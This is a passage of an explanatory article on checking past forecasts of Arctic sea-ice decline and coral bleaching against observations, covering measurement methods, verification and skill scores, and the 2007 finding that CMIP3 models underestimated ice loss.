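# How well early forecasts of Arctic sea-ice loss and coral-reef decline have matched observations

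## Sea ice, coral reefs and the forecasts made about them

Sea ice is frozen seawater that floats on the polar oceans. Coral reefs are limestone structures that colonies of small animals build in warm, shallow seas. Global warming is shrinking both, because more ice melts each summer than forty years ago and hot water kills corals. Since the 1980s scientists have published forecasts of how quickly these losses would come. Some gave dates, such as the year the Arctic Ocean would first lose its summer ice, or the decade by which reefs would bleach almost every year. Some of those dates have now passed. Satellites have recorded the ice since 1979, and divers have surveyed some reefs for almost as long, so researchers can compare the early forecasts with what happened.

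Some early forecasts of Arctic sea-ice loss were too slow and others too fast. The climate models behind the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, underestimated how fast the ice would shrink. Most models in the next two generations did too, according to Climate.gov's *Five things to understand about an “ice-free” Arctic*. By contrast, one group extended a straight line through ice-volume data from 1996 to 2007 and put the earliest ice-free Arctic in 2016, give or take three years. In September 2019, at the end of that window, more than 4 million square kilometres of ice remained. Jahn, Holland and Kay (2024), in *Projections of an ice-free Arctic Ocean*, use the case to warn against extending short trends, because the ice does not decline at a constant rate.

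Other forecasts were about right, and many others cannot be checked yet because they concern the 2030s or later. Judging any of them depends on how the forecaster defined "ice-free" or "bleached" and on how people measure the ice and the coral.

### How scientists measure the ice

Arctic sea ice grows through autumn and winter, peaks around March and melts until September. CIRES's *Arctic sea ice record low maximum strikes again* (2026) reported that the ice peaked on 15 March 2026 at 14.29 million square kilometres, which tied for the lowest winter maximum on record. By mid-September about two-thirds of that ice had melted. Most forecasts concern the September minimum.

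The usual measure of that low point is sea-ice extent, the total area of all the ocean grid cells in which ice covers at least 15% of the surface. Sea-ice area counts only the ice itself and leaves out the open water between floes, so it is always smaller. *Frequently Asked Questions on Arctic sea ice*, from the National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC) at the University of Colorado Boulder, gives an example of three cells, each 625 square kilometres, in which ice covers 16%, 2% and 90% of the surface. The second cell is below the threshold, so neither measure includes it. Extent is 2 × 625 = 1,250 square kilometres, while area is 16% of 625 plus 90% of 625, or about 662 square kilometres.

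Extent is a cruder measure than area, but it is preferable because summer meltwater distorts it less. Ponds on top of the ice look like open sea to a satellite sensor, so measured area is too low in the season that matters most. Extent is less affected because it depends only on whether a cell passes 15% ice cover. Scott gives a second reason in *What is the difference between sea ice area and extent?* The satellites do not pass directly over the North Pole, and the gap in their coverage has shrunk over time. NSIDC counts the largest version of the gap as ice-covered in every year, so that better satellites do not create a false trend.

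Sea-ice volume is area multiplied by thickness, so it can fall while extent stays the same. A floe that thins from three metres to two loses a third of its volume. Thickness is harder to observe from space than extent, and many volume figures come partly from models. ICCI's *2026 Arctic Sea Ice Maximum Among Lowest on Record* (2026) put total volume in March 2026 at the lowest on record, about 15% below mid-March 2024, with most of the ice under two metres thick.

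The satellite record of sea ice comes from passive microwave sensors, which detect microwave energy emitted by the Earth's surface. This energy passes through cloud and does not depend on sunlight, so the record has no gap during the polar night. The resolution is coarse, and the mapped ice edge can be off by 25 to 50 kilometres. NSIDC estimates that its extent figures may differ from the true extent by 50,000 to 1 million square kilometres, depending on the season. Because the error is about the same every year, the uncertainty when comparing one September with another is 20,000 to 30,000 square kilometres.

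A forecast needs checking against the same kind of data it was based on. For the 2025 Arctic sea-ice minimum, NSIDC gave 4.60 million square kilometres, while the Met Office's *Briefing on the Arctic sea ice minimum and Antarctic sea ice maximum* (2025), which uses a European satellite record, gave 5.15 million. The figures differ because the two groups process their measurements differently, and neither is a mistake. The instruments also change. In 2025 NSIDC had to take its September figure from a Japanese satellite, for the first time in 38 years according to Mongabay's *No new record low for Arctic sea ice loss in 2025* (2025).

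Summer sea ice can also be measured by its daily minimum or its September average. The daily minimum is the lowest point of the year, and NSIDC smooths it over five days so that one storm does not decide the result. The September average covers the whole month, so it is higher than a minimum that falls within it. The choice can change the forecast date of an ice-free Arctic. In many runs of a single climate model, Jahn and colleagues found that the first day below the ice-free threshold came an average of four years before the first September that averaged below it. Both happened in the same year in 44% of the runs, but they were ten or more years apart in a fifth of them.

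### What "ice-free" means

Researchers call the Arctic "ice-free" when its sea-ice extent is below 1 million square kilometres, at which point most Arctic waterways would be open to ships. The average summer minimum between 1981 and 2010 was more than 6 million. Early studies used the term literally, for zero extent. Researchers changed the definition because winds and currents pile up old, thick ice along the northern coasts of Greenland and the Canadian islands. In projections, this ice lasts for more than a decade after the rest of the ocean has cleared in September, so a forecast of zero ice would mostly depend on when that coastal ice melted.

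The threshold of one million square kilometres for an "ice-free" Arctic is a convention, and nothing physical happens when the ice crosses it. If scientists had worked in square miles, they would have picked a different round number. Walter Meier of NSIDC notes in *Five things to understand about an "ice-free" Arctic* that the Arctic is already drastically different at 3 or 4 million square kilometres.

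Researchers have applied the threshold in several ways, so two forecasts whose dates differ by a decade may not actually disagree. "Ice-free" can refer to a single day, one September average, or several years running, such as five ice-free Septembers in a row. It can also refer to area instead of extent. In the models that Jahn and colleagues selected for their match with past observations, switching from extent to area brought the first ice-free September forward by eight years on average, and by 47 in one case. Consistently ice-free conditions are projected to come later than the first ice-free year, by a few years if emissions are very high and by about 15 if they are low.

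### The ice in 2026

Arctic sea ice reached its 2026 minimum extent of 4.60 million square kilometres on 12 September. NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026) ranks it level with 2008, 2010 and 2025, because NSIDC treats minimums within 40,000 square kilometres of each other as ties. Thoman's *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum* (2026) ranks it tied for eleventh, apparently because it compares the figures directly, and the 2008 figure is slightly lower.

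The decline is larger than the ranking suggests. The twenty lowest minimums since 1979 all occurred in the last twenty years, 2007 to 2026. This year's minimum was nearly 15% below the lowest before 2007, and Thoman estimates that the typical minimum has fallen 34% since the early 1980s. The record low is still 3.39 million square kilometres, set on 17 September 2012, according to NSIDC's *2025 Arctic sea ice minimum squeezes into the ten lowest minimums* (2025). The second lowest, in 2020, was 3.82 million.

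Since 2007, however, the minimum has shown no significant trend. In fifteen of those twenty years it was between 4.1 and 4.8 million square kilometres. Scientists still disagree about why. Thoman suggests that the ice in the more southerly Arctic seas now largely melts away by early September, which leaves ice mostly north of 76°N, where the season of strong sunshine is short. Climate.us' *Arctic sea ice 2026 summer minimum extent tied for 10th lowest* (2026) gives a related explanation, the earlier loss of thick ice that had survived several summers, and says that natural variability may also play a part. It rejects the idea that the ice is recovering. Because of the plateau, a forecast of steady decline could look far too cautious when checked in 2012 and much better when checked in 2026.

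### Corals, heat and bleaching

A coral is a colony of tiny animals, called polyps, that together build a hard skeleton of calcium carbonate. Single-celled algae live inside their tissues. The coral gives the algae shelter and the compounds they need for photosynthesis, and the algae supply it with sugars and amino acids. This partnership can break down when the water is as little as 1 to 2 °C above the normal temperature of the warmest month. The coral loses its algae, the white skeleton shows through the clear tissue, and the animal begins to starve. Scientists first observed mass bleaching, in which this happens to corals across a wide region at once, in the early 1980s.

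A bleached coral is still alive, and it can regain its algae and recover if the water cools soon enough. If the heat lasts, it often dies, and a badly bleached reef can take decades to recover fully even in good conditions. A forecast of bleaching is therefore different from a forecast of coral death, because a reef can bleach without its corals dying.

To judge when heat becomes dangerous, researchers use a running total of heat stress, the degree heating week. NOAA Coral Reef Watch's *Methodology, Product Description, and Data Availability* sets out the calculation. (NOAA is the US ocean and weather agency, and Coral Reef Watch is its satellite programme for reefs.) For each patch of ocean, the programme first works out the normal temperature of the hottest month. Each day it subtracts that figure from the current sea temperature. If the difference is 1 °C or more, the day counts, and otherwise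 the programme ignores it. It adds up the daily differences over the past 84 days, or 12 weeks, and divides by 7 to turn degree-days into degree-weeks:

DHW = (sum of daily excesses of at least 1 °C over the last 84 days) ÷ 7

If only four days in the 12 weeks were hotter than normal, by 1.0, 2.0, 0.8 and 1.2 °C, the 0.8 is left out because it is below the 1 °C cut-off. The other three add up to 4.2, which divided by seven gives 0.6 °C-weeks, a very small amount. Water that stays 1.5 °C above normal for three weeks gives 4.5 °C-weeks. Because of the cut-off, even ten weeks at 0.9 °C above normal add up to zero.

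Field observations link heat stress of 4 °C-weeks with bleaching across a whole reef, and 8 °C-weeks with the death of the more heat-sensitive corals. After the extreme heat of 2023, NOAA added higher alert levels. The highest begins at 20 °C-weeks, when more than 80% of corals may die. These thresholds are rules of thumb drawn from many reefs, so a particular reef may do better or worse. The programme measures heat stress against a fixed baseline, the years 1985 to 1990 plus 1993, partly to avoid assuming that corals adapt as fast as the sea warms. Long-range reef forecasts depend partly on whether corals do adapt.

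### Counting coral

The usual measure of a reef's condition is coral cover, the share of its surface occupied by living hard coral. The Australian Institute of Marine Science (AIMS) has one of the longest records, having surveyed the Great Barrier Reef since the early 1980s. In its broadest method, the manta tow, a small boat pulls a snorkeller along the edge of the reef on a rope about 17 metres long. Every two minutes the boat stops and the snorkeller records a visual estimate of how much of the slope below was living coral. Two boats set off in opposite directions and meet on the far side of the reef. AIMS averages all the tows to get the reef's coral cover.

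Researchers developed the manta tow technique in 1969 to count crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, on reefs in Micronesia. *Crown-of-thorns starfish and coral surveys using the manta tow technique* (Miller, Jonker and Coleman, 2019) cites several tests that found it relatively accurate over large areas in clear water. The technique does not work in murky water, so AIMS leaves out the inshore reefs. The surveys also cover only the slope around a reef's edge.

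For finer detail, divers return to marked sites and photograph the seabed along fixed lines 50 metres long. According to AIMS's *Reef monitoring sampling methods*, analysts identify what lies under five points on each of 40 photographs, or 200 points per line. Software makes the first identification and people check it. If 50 of the 200 points fall on living hard coral, cover is 25%.

AIMS records bleaching as a percentage of the living coral, so a survey during a heatwave can find high coral cover on a bleached reef. Any coral deaths show up only in a later survey.

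### Models, scenarios and chance

Most long-range sea-ice forecasts, and many reef forecasts, start from a climate model. This computer program divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid and calculates, in time steps, how heat, air and water move between the cells and how ice forms and melts. Reef forecasters use the model's sea temperatures to compute future heat stress on reefs.

Modellers have to supply the forcing, the outside influences on the climate such as greenhouse gases, aerosols (fine airborne particles) and volcanic eruptions. They use observations for past years and an emissions scenario, a path that emissions might follow, for future years. The models in CMIP6, the most recent collection that the IPCC has used, run on observed forcing up to 2014 and on scenarios after that. The results for the scenario years are projections, which are claims about what will happen if emissions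 follow that path. Better models cannot remove this condition, because emissions depend on what governments and societies do.

Even when the forcing is known, the climate fluctuates by itself through shifts in winds and ocean currents, and this natural variability can speed up or slow down ice loss for a decade or more. A single series of measurements combines it with the forced change, which is the part that outside influences cause. Mitchell Bushuk, a sea-ice modeller at NOAA, compares the observed record to one roll of the dice, because the same warming could have produced a faster or slower loss of ice.

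To separate forced change from chance, modellers run a model many times with identical forcing but very slightly different starting conditions, producing a set of diverging runs called an ensemble. Averaging the runs largely cancels the chance fluctuations and leaves the forced change, while the spread between runs shows how far chance alone can shift the result. If an ensemble combines different models, the spread also includes their disagreements about physics. For the date of the first ice-free September, Jahn and colleagues put the uncertainty from natural variability at about 20 years and the range between unselected models at more than 100 years.

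The observed ice can therefore differ somewhat from an ensemble's average without showing that the model is wrong. A very precise date is also suspect. Bushuk would distrust any forecast of the first ice-free summer with a range narrower than 20 years, and the extrapolation to 2016 had a range of six years.

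## How to check an old climate forecast

The order of steps matters when checking an old forecast. The checker first finds the original text, writes down exactly what it claimed and picks an observed record to compare it with. They then correct for the forcing that actually occurred, allow for natural variability and compare the forecast with a simple benchmark before judging how well it did.

### What the forecaster claimed

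Most people read about old forecasts second-hand, in accounts that leave out the conditions. *Environmental apocalypse predictions have failed for half a century*, by Ebell, says a US Navy scientist concluded that the Arctic's summer ice would all be gone by 2016, but the published figure was an earliest date with a margin of three years either way. A news report may have left out such details if it gives a single year instead of a range, doesn't mention emissions, or states flatly that something "will" happen. Forecasters often write that something "could" happen by a certain date. Without a probability, that claim is almost impossible to check, because it can be true even if the event never happens.

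Sometimes little of the original forecast survives. In 1988 the NASA climate scientist James Hansen presented a forecast of global warming to the US Congress. The climate modellers Julia Hargreaves and James Annan later tried to re-run his model, Annan writes on their blog, julesandjames (2010). The code still existed, but other people had updated it and it now gave substantially different results, so Hargreaves and Annan could check only one printed graph of global temperature.

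From the text, the checker records the quantity, threshold, date, region, stated probability and emissions condition. For example, an imaginary sea-ice forecast might give a 66% chance that, if emissions keep rising, September-average extent across the whole Arctic will fall below 1 million square kilometres for the first time by 2040. Old forecasts often omit some of these details. Guessing them is risky, because a guess can make a bad forecast look accurate or a good one look wrong.

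Mixing up extent and area is a common error at this stage. Comparing a projection of area with a record of extent makes the forecast appear to predict too much ice loss. The mistake shows up as a gap between the two lines in the years before the forecast begins. Extent also depends on the size of the grid cells, as Notz (2015) points out in *How well must climate models agree with observations*. Larger cells usually give a larger extent, so a coarse model and a fine satellite grid can give different extents for the same ice.

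Only observations made after publication can test a forecast, because modellers already know the past climate when they adjust uncertain parts of their models, a process called tuning. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) therefore starts each comparison in the year the projection was published. People also often judge a forecast before the date it was made for, or before enough years have passed to separate a trend from chance. Hausfather and colleagues left the projection in the IPCC's 2007 report out of their main analysis because the observations used in the comparison ended in 2017, and ten years was too short to draw many useful conclusions.

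### Choosing the observations

Observations contain errors too. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, notes that people mostly ignore these errors, which is acceptable when they are much smaller than the expected forecast errors. For sea-ice area, they are too large to ignore. Notz compared two standard methods of turning satellite microwave data into September ice area, and their long-term averages differed by more than 1 million square kilometres, which is the threshold for calling the Arctic ice-free. Both methods start from the same raw data, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

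Checking a forecast against several records shows whether the verdict depends on the choice of record. Hausfather and colleagues used five records of global temperature, but they could not remove one mismatch. The models calculate air temperature everywhere, while the records combine air temperature over land with water temperature at sea. Warming trends come out about 7% lower when researchers blend a model's output in the same way, but the old models did not supply the sea temperatures needed to do this. The comparison therefore made the models look slightly too warm.

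The observational record also has to be relevant to the forecast being checked. The climate scientist Isaac Held wrote in *How (not) to evaluate climate models* (2015) that there are hundreds if not thousands of interesting ways to compare a model with observations, and that the hard part is knowing which ones matter for a given projection.

### Correcting for forcing

A climate projection can be wrong even when its physics is right if emissions depart from the path it assumed. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Didn't the First Earth Day's Predictions Come True*, some of the dire predictions of 1970 rested on faulty logic, but others failed because the warnings changed what people did.

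Hausfather and colleagues separate the physics from the emissions by working out how much warming each model produced per unit of forcing. Scientists measure forcing in watts per square metre, and doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7. The calculation is:

implied warming for doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in human-caused forcing)

Suppose a model projected 0.30 °C of warming per decade while assuming that forcing would rise by 0.60 watts per square metre per decade. The world then warmed by 0.20 °C per decade, but forcing rose by only 0.40. The model overestimated the warming rate by 50%. However, the ratio of warming to forcing was the same in the model and the world, equivalent to 1.85 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide, so the whole error came from the assumed forcing. For sea ice, researchers can make a similar correction by calculating the ice lost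 per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted.

The method assumes that warming keeps pace with forcing. This is reasonable when forcing rises steadily, but much less so when it jumps or stops rising, because the oceans take decades to catch up.

### Allowing for chance

Notz also uses the comparison between the climate and a roll of the dice to explain how to judge a model. If a computer model of a die produces a 1, a 3 and another 3, and a real die then lands on 6, the mismatch doesn't mean the model needs fixing.

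He gives an example from a model built at his own institute, the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg. Two runs of the model had identical forcing and differed only very slightly in their starting conditions in 1850. Between 1979 and 2012, Arctic sea ice grew in one run and shrank in the other much as it did in reality. Shortly after 2012 the two runs became almost identical. Someone who had seen only the run in which the ice grew would have rejected a model that could match the observations.

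To estimate how much chance can affect sea-ice trends, Notz looked at 30-year trends in September ice area across 28 CMIP5 models. He took the models whose runs included the observed trend and treated every trend those models produced as possible. On this estimate, the ice could have declined twice as fast as it did, or even grown, under the same forcing. Only a very few models had runs outside this range. So the observations need not fall in the middle of an ensemble, and if the real history was unlikely, a good ensemble would contain few runs like it.

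Passing a test this lenient is weak evidence that a model is accurate, since a wide range of trends would pass. Notz also took his range from the models themselves, because the satellite record is too short to show how large natural swings are. If the models exaggerate those swings, he has accepted some bad models.

A mismatch would still count against a model if, for example, no run in a large ensemble reached the observed trend, or if a predicted date was wrong by more than chance can explain. For the first ice-free September, that margin is about 20 years. Notz calculated that if the first one falls between 2020 and 2080, only six to eight of the 28 models will be within 20 years of it. The other 20 or so will have been inadequate for predicting the date, but nobody can yet tell which they are.

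Yearly cycles test a model better than long-term trends do, because a 35-year record contains 35 separate cycles of winter growth and summer melt but only five overlapping 30-year trends. Ice area varies by about 8.5 million square kilometres over the year, and few of the model runs match that, even allowing for chance. However, Notz found no clear link between a model's error in this seasonal range and how fast it loses ice, so the error does not help to correct the model's predicted ice-free date.

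### Comparing with a simple benchmark

A forecast can be close to the truth because the thing was easy to forecast. Forecasters therefore measure skill, which is accuracy relative to a simple reference such as "no change". The general formula that the American Meteorological Society gives reduces, for errors, to:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the benchmark)

A perfect forecast scores 1, one that only matches the benchmark scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. When the benchmark is "no change", its error equals the observed change. So a forecast that overestimates warming by 50% scores 0.5, and one that predicts more than double the actual warming scores below 0.

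Whether a forecast looks skilful can depend on the benchmark. Annan and Hargreaves tested two for Hansen's 1988 forecast, "no change" and "the recent trend continues". In the historical record up to then, "no change" gave better 20-year forecasts because earlier trends, such as the warming from 1910 to 1940, had ended abruptly. "No change" was therefore the fair benchmark for 1988, and Hansen's forecast beat it easily. Annan says most people today would bet on the trend continuing, which is a harder benchmark to beat. Suckling and Smith (2013) tested climate models on forecasts about a decade ahead and found that they were not significantly more skilful than a simple statistical model built from past data.

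The start year also matters for sea ice. A forecaster in the early 1980s could beat a forecast of "no change" fairly easily, but one in 2007, at the start of the plateau, would have found that very hard.

*Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (2019) argues that a perfect skill score is often out of reach for a probabilistic forecast, because nobody knows the starting conditions exactly. A score of 0.7 may then be close to the best possible. Skill also differs from consistency, which is whether the forecast and the observations agree within their uncertainties. A vague forecast can be consistent with almost any observations and still have no skill.

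### The five verdicts

A forecast has held if the observations fall within its stated range after correcting for forcing and allowing for chance. It was too cautious if the change came sooner or faster than that, and too alarming if the change came later or more slowly. A forecast is not yet due if its date lies ahead or if too few years have passed to tell a trend from chance. A forecast is uncheckable if the text leaves out an essential detail, such as the threshold or the date, or if nobody has measured the quantity.

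A forecast's raw numbers can differ in accuracy from its numbers after correction for the difference between assumed and actual forcing, so both results are worth reporting. The raw result shows how far off the forecast was for a coastal planner who relied on it, whatever the cause of the error, and the corrected result helps someone decide whether to trust the model's physics.

### Which forecasts to check

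Even a careful check of old forecasts can mislead if someone chose them for how they turned out. In 2019 the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank where Ebell was a director, published a list of 50 years of environmental predictions. The Washington Times (2019) reported that none of the "apocalyptic predictions with due dates as of today" had come true. The institute described its material as "notably wild predictions from notable people in government and science", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Decades of Failed Eco-Pocalypse Predictions*. Because the institute chose wild predictions, its list cannot show how often scientists' forecasts fail. Watts Up With That?'s *Failed Climate Prediction Timeline*, which the blog was still updating in December 2026, collects only failed predictions, as its title indicates.

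A list of only successes is misleading, as is a list of only failures. JWGFVR's guide contains a made-up year of daily rain forecasts that shows why. The forecaster predicted rain on 120 days, and it rained on 82 of them. It also rained on 23 days when the forecast was dry. Publishing only the 82 hits would make the forecaster look infallible, although about a third of the rain forecasts were wrong. Publishing only the 38 false alarms would make the same forecaster look hopeless. Neither list would include the 23 missed days. Lists of failed climate predictions similarly leave out forecasts that were too cautious, like the IPCC's 2007 projections of sea ice, because they did not sound extreme at the time.

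A fairer list needs a rule for which forecasts to include, set before looking at the results. For sea ice and reefs, a workable rule is to take every projection in successive IPCC reports and add the most cited papers of each period. The IPCC reports come out at regular intervals, and nobody can change their contents afterwards. The cited papers add influential forecasts that the IPCC left out. A forecast can also attract citations because it failed spectacularly, so it is better to count only citations from the first few years after publication.

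Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) applied such a rule in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*. They searched 32 internal company documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers for every projection that gave both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide. Of the 16 they found, between 63% and 83% proved accurate. The weakness of this sample is that the researchers could include only the internal documents that had become public.

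### Seventeen projections of global temperature

Hausfather and colleagues also used a rule to choose which projections to check. They searched for papers from before the early 1990s that gave projected temperatures for at least two dates along with future carbon dioxide levels, and found 14 projections in 11 papers. They added the main projections from the first three IPCC reports, of 1990, 1996 and 2001, for a total of 17. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero.

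On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little. After the correction for forcing, 14 were consistent. The average skill score, measured against a forecast of no change, was 0.69 on both measures.

The count rose from 10 to 14 because five projections that had failed on temperature now passed, while one that had passed now failed. The one that now failed was J. Murray Mitchell's from 1970, which had one of the best temperature scores. Several models of that period assumed that the atmosphere responds to forcing at once, which ignored the heat the oceans absorb and made the models too sensitive. They also left out every forcing except carbon dioxide, which made their total forcing too low. The two errors roughly cancelled, so Mitchell's projection would probably be listed as a success, and the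 problem appears only after correcting for forcing.

| Projection | Skill, temperature alone | Consistent? | Skill, corrected for forcing | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | Yes | 0.41 | No |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | No | 0.42 | No |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1981, scenario 1 | 0.93 | Yes | 0.74 | Yes |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, scenario A | 0.38 | No | 0.81 | Yes |
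| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, scenario B | 0.48 | No | 0.79 | Yes |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, scenario C | 0.66 | No | 0.28 | No |

Hansen's 1988 forecast had three scenarios, and he considered B the most plausible. Scenario B projected about 54% more warming than occurred, which on the simple formula gives a skill of 0.46, close to the published 0.48. Much of the excess came from methane and halocarbons (a group of industrial gases), which Hansen expected to increase faster than they did. Overall, scenario B's forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing. Adjusting for this by dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, which leaves about 21% excess warming and raises the skill to 0.79. The remaining excess is within the uncertainties, though the model may also have been too sensitive or warmed too quickly, as Annan suggested in 2010.

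The correction breaks down for Scenario C, whose forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000 while the real forcing kept rising. The two were no longer comparable, so the model's corrected score is poor under C, although it passed under A and B.

The 17 projections are not fully independent tests, because five came from Hansen's group. Global average temperature is also relatively easy to forecast and check, because it has long records and fairly small natural swings. Hargreaves and Annan (2014), in *Can we trust climate models*, consider models credible on broad patterns, including the prediction that high latitudes warm more than the tropics, but found little evidence that forecasts are trustworthy at fine spatial scales or over periods of a few years to a decade. Most reef forecasts need temperatures for particular patches of sea, and sea-ice forecasts for specific dates are affected by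 natural swings that can last a decade or more.

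## Early model projections of sea-ice loss against the satellite record

The earliest model projections of Arctic sea ice gave no dates. In *Sensitivity of a Global Climate Model to an Increase of CO2 Concentration*, Manabe and Stouffer (1980) ran a global climate model with normal and with quadrupled carbon dioxide. They compared the two climates only after each had settled, so the results can't be matched to particular years. With four times the carbon dioxide, the model's Arctic ice was thinner and covered less sea, and the Arctic warmed much more in winter than in summer. The real ice has since thinned and shrunk, as the model projected. The size of the projected change can't yet be checked, because the air now holds only about one and a half times as much carbon dioxide as before industrialisation.

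Two decades later, the summary of the IPCC's 2001 report was hardly more specific. It projected that Northern Hemisphere sea-ice extent would decrease further but gave no amount or date. That projection was also correct, but almost any decline would have matched it.

Vinnikov and colleagues (1999, *Science*) compared the observed ice with two climate models, one American and one British. The loss between 1953 and 1998 agreed with runs that included rising greenhouse gases and sulphate aerosols. A trend that large almost never appeared in long runs with constant forcing, and the team estimated the probability that natural variability alone had caused it at below 0.1%. Both models projected that the ice would keep thinning and shrinking through the twenty-first century. That has held so far, although most of the loss of September ice came before 2008.

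The Arctic Climate Impact Assessment, a 2004 report for the governments of the Arctic countries, projected that summer sea ice would shrink by more than half by the end of this century. That figure was the average of five models, some of which showed nearly all of the ice disappearing. The projection can't be fully checked until 2100, but it already looks cautious, since by Thoman's estimate the typical minimum has fallen 34% since the early 1980s.

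Holland and colleagues (2006) examined seven runs of one American model, CCSM3, to see whether sea-ice loss would be gradual. Sudden collapses were common, with ice shrinking about four times as fast as in comparable observed periods. In the most extreme case, September extent fell from 6 million to 2 million square kilometres within a decade, and the ocean was nearly ice-free by 2040. Thin ice melts through to open water more easily than thick ice, and open water absorbs sunlight that ice would have reflected, which causes more melting. The collapses came when the ocean was also carrying more heat into the Arctic. Observed September extent has not fallen by 4 million square kilometres in any decade so far, though 2040 has not yet arrived.

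### The 2007 comparison

*Arctic sea ice decline* (Stroeve, Holland and colleagues, 2007) changed how scientists saw the models behind the IPCC's 2007 report, a collection known as CMIP3. The paper tested them against September ice extent from 1953 to 2006. For the years before the continuous satellite record begins in 1979, it used the first satellite observations and reports from ships and aircraft.

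The comparison used only the 13 of 18 models whose average September extent between 1953 and 1995 was within 20% of the observed average, because a percentage trend depends on how much ice a model starts with. The models ran on estimates of past forcing for the twentieth century, then on the A1B scenario, in which carbon dioxide rises from about 370 parts per million in 2000 to 720 in 2100.

From 1953 to 2006 the observed ice shrank by 7.8% a decade, while the model average shrank by 2.5%. No single run showed a decline as fast as the observed one, and the largest was 5.4%. For 1979 to 2006, when the observations are more reliable, the figures were 9.1% and 4.3%. Five of the 29 runs had trends comparable with the observed one, all from two models, CCSM3 and the British HadGEM1. The models also underestimated the loss in March, when the ice is near its greatest extent. They simulated a decline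 of 0.6% a decade between 1953 and 2006, against an observed 1.8%.

The averages hide a wide spread. The table gives the September decline in percent per decade.

| | 1953–2006 | 1979–2006 | 1995–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 7.8 | 9.1 | 17.9 |
| Average of 13 models | 2.5 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| HadGEM1 (UK), one run | 4.9 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| CCSM3 (US), average of its runs | 4.0 | 7.2 | 19.1 |
| CCSM3, slowest and fastest run | 2.5 to 5.4 | 2.7 to 10.8 | 10.7 to 28.3 |
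| MRI CGCM2.3.2 (Japan), average of its runs | 1.4 | 1.7 | ice grew by 7.0 |

Between 1979 and 2006, one CCSM3 run lost ice four times as fast as another by chance alone. But the Japanese model's runs were all slow to lose ice over the satellite years, and in the last period they all gained ice while the real Arctic was losing it faster than ever. Chance could hardly produce that in every run, so the model was probably at fault.

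The paper's best-known figure is that the summer ice was about 30 years ahead of the model average, meaning that the average model would not have had as little September ice as the real Arctic until roughly the mid-2030s. This figure compares amounts of ice, whereas the trends compare rates of change. In NSIDC's *Models underestimate loss of Arctic sea ice*, the press release for the paper, Stroeve suggested that the summer ice might disappear considerably earlier than the IPCC's projection of some time between 2050 and well beyond 2100.

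The CMIP3 models failed to reproduce a decline that was already largely on record when modellers built them.

### Chance or insensitive models

Stroeve and colleagues offered two explanations. Either a rare natural fluctuation had added to the forced loss in the real Arctic, and 29 model runs were too few to include a similar one, or the models as a group responded too weakly to greenhouse gases.

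There was some evidence that a natural fluctuation contributed to the ice loss. From 1989 to 1995 a pattern of winter winds around the Arctic, the Northern Annular Mode, was in its strongest positive phase for more than a century. The winds pushed much of the Arctic's thick ice into the Atlantic through Fram Strait, the gap between Greenland and Svalbard. The thinner ice left behind melted more easily in later summers. Warmer water also arrived from the Atlantic and the Pacific.

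To test whether a few years of heavy loss caused by chance explained most of the gap, the researchers ended the comparison in 2001, before the heaviest losses. The gap was nearly as wide. Observed ice loss was 6.9% a decade, compared with 2.2% in the model average and 4.3% in the fastest run. The test is not decisive, because the winds had been strengthening since the 1960s and had probably also helped to remove ice over much of the longer period.

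There was also evidence against the models. Most gave the ice in each grid cell a single thickness, although real ice of the same average thickness contains thin patches that melt through early. Many represented the ocean's circulation poorly. Several had ice that was too thick, according to the NSIDC release, and thick ice takes longer to melt. The two models that matched observations best over the satellite years, CCSM3 and HadGEM1, had some of the more sophisticated treatments of sea ice. This is what one would expect if missing ice physics was part of the problem, though two models are a small sample.

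The paper also estimated how much of the observed loss was forced. The simpler of its two methods divides the model average by the observed trend:

forced share = average modelled trend ÷ observed trend

Dividing the modelled trend by the observed trend gives a forced share of 33% for 1953 to 2006 (2.55 ÷ 7.77) and 47% for 1979 to 2006 (4.26 ÷ 9.12). The other method subtracts the modelled change since 1953 from each year's observed extent, fits a new trend to the remainder and counts the reduction in the trend as the forced part. It gives 38% and 57% for the same periods. These results are usually summarised as showing that greenhouse gases and other outside influences had caused about half of the loss since 1979.

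This calculation cannot show which of the two explanations is right, because it assumes that the model average gives the correct forced change. If the models respond too weakly, the true forced share is larger, as stated in the paper. The assumption also leaves 5.2 percentage points of loss per decade for natural variability to explain from 1953 to 2006, but the fastest run exceeded the model average by only 2.9 points. So if the models had the forced loss right, they probably underestimated how much the ice varies naturally.

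Part of the mismatch came from the observations. In *Trends in Arctic sea ice extent from CMIP5, CMIP3 and observations* (2012), Stroeve, Kattsov and colleagues, including most of the 2007 team, found that the pre-1979 part of the record did not join smoothly to the satellite part. Matching the two over the years in which they overlapped lowered the early summer extents and cut the observed trend for 1953 to 2011 from 9.0% a decade to 6.3%. A proportional correction would reduce the 2007 paper's 7.8% to about 5.5%, almost level with the fastest model run. The statement that no run matched the long record is therefore weaker than it looked, although the model average would still show less than half the observed loss. The models were also too slow in the 1979 to 2006 comparison, which doesn't depend on the early data.

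Evidence from 2007 indicated that the CMIP3 projections underestimated sea-ice loss, but it was still unclear how much of the error came from the models and how much from chance.

### The next two generations

For the 2013 IPCC report, modelling centres produced a new collection of simulations, CMIP5. Stroeve and colleagues compared 56 runs from 20 of its models with the satellite record from 1979 to 2011. They switched from percentages to square kilometres, which removes the problem of models starting with different amounts of ice. The observed September extent fell by 0.84 million square kilometres a decade, compared with 0.50 million for the CMIP5 average and 0.35 million for the CMIP3 average.

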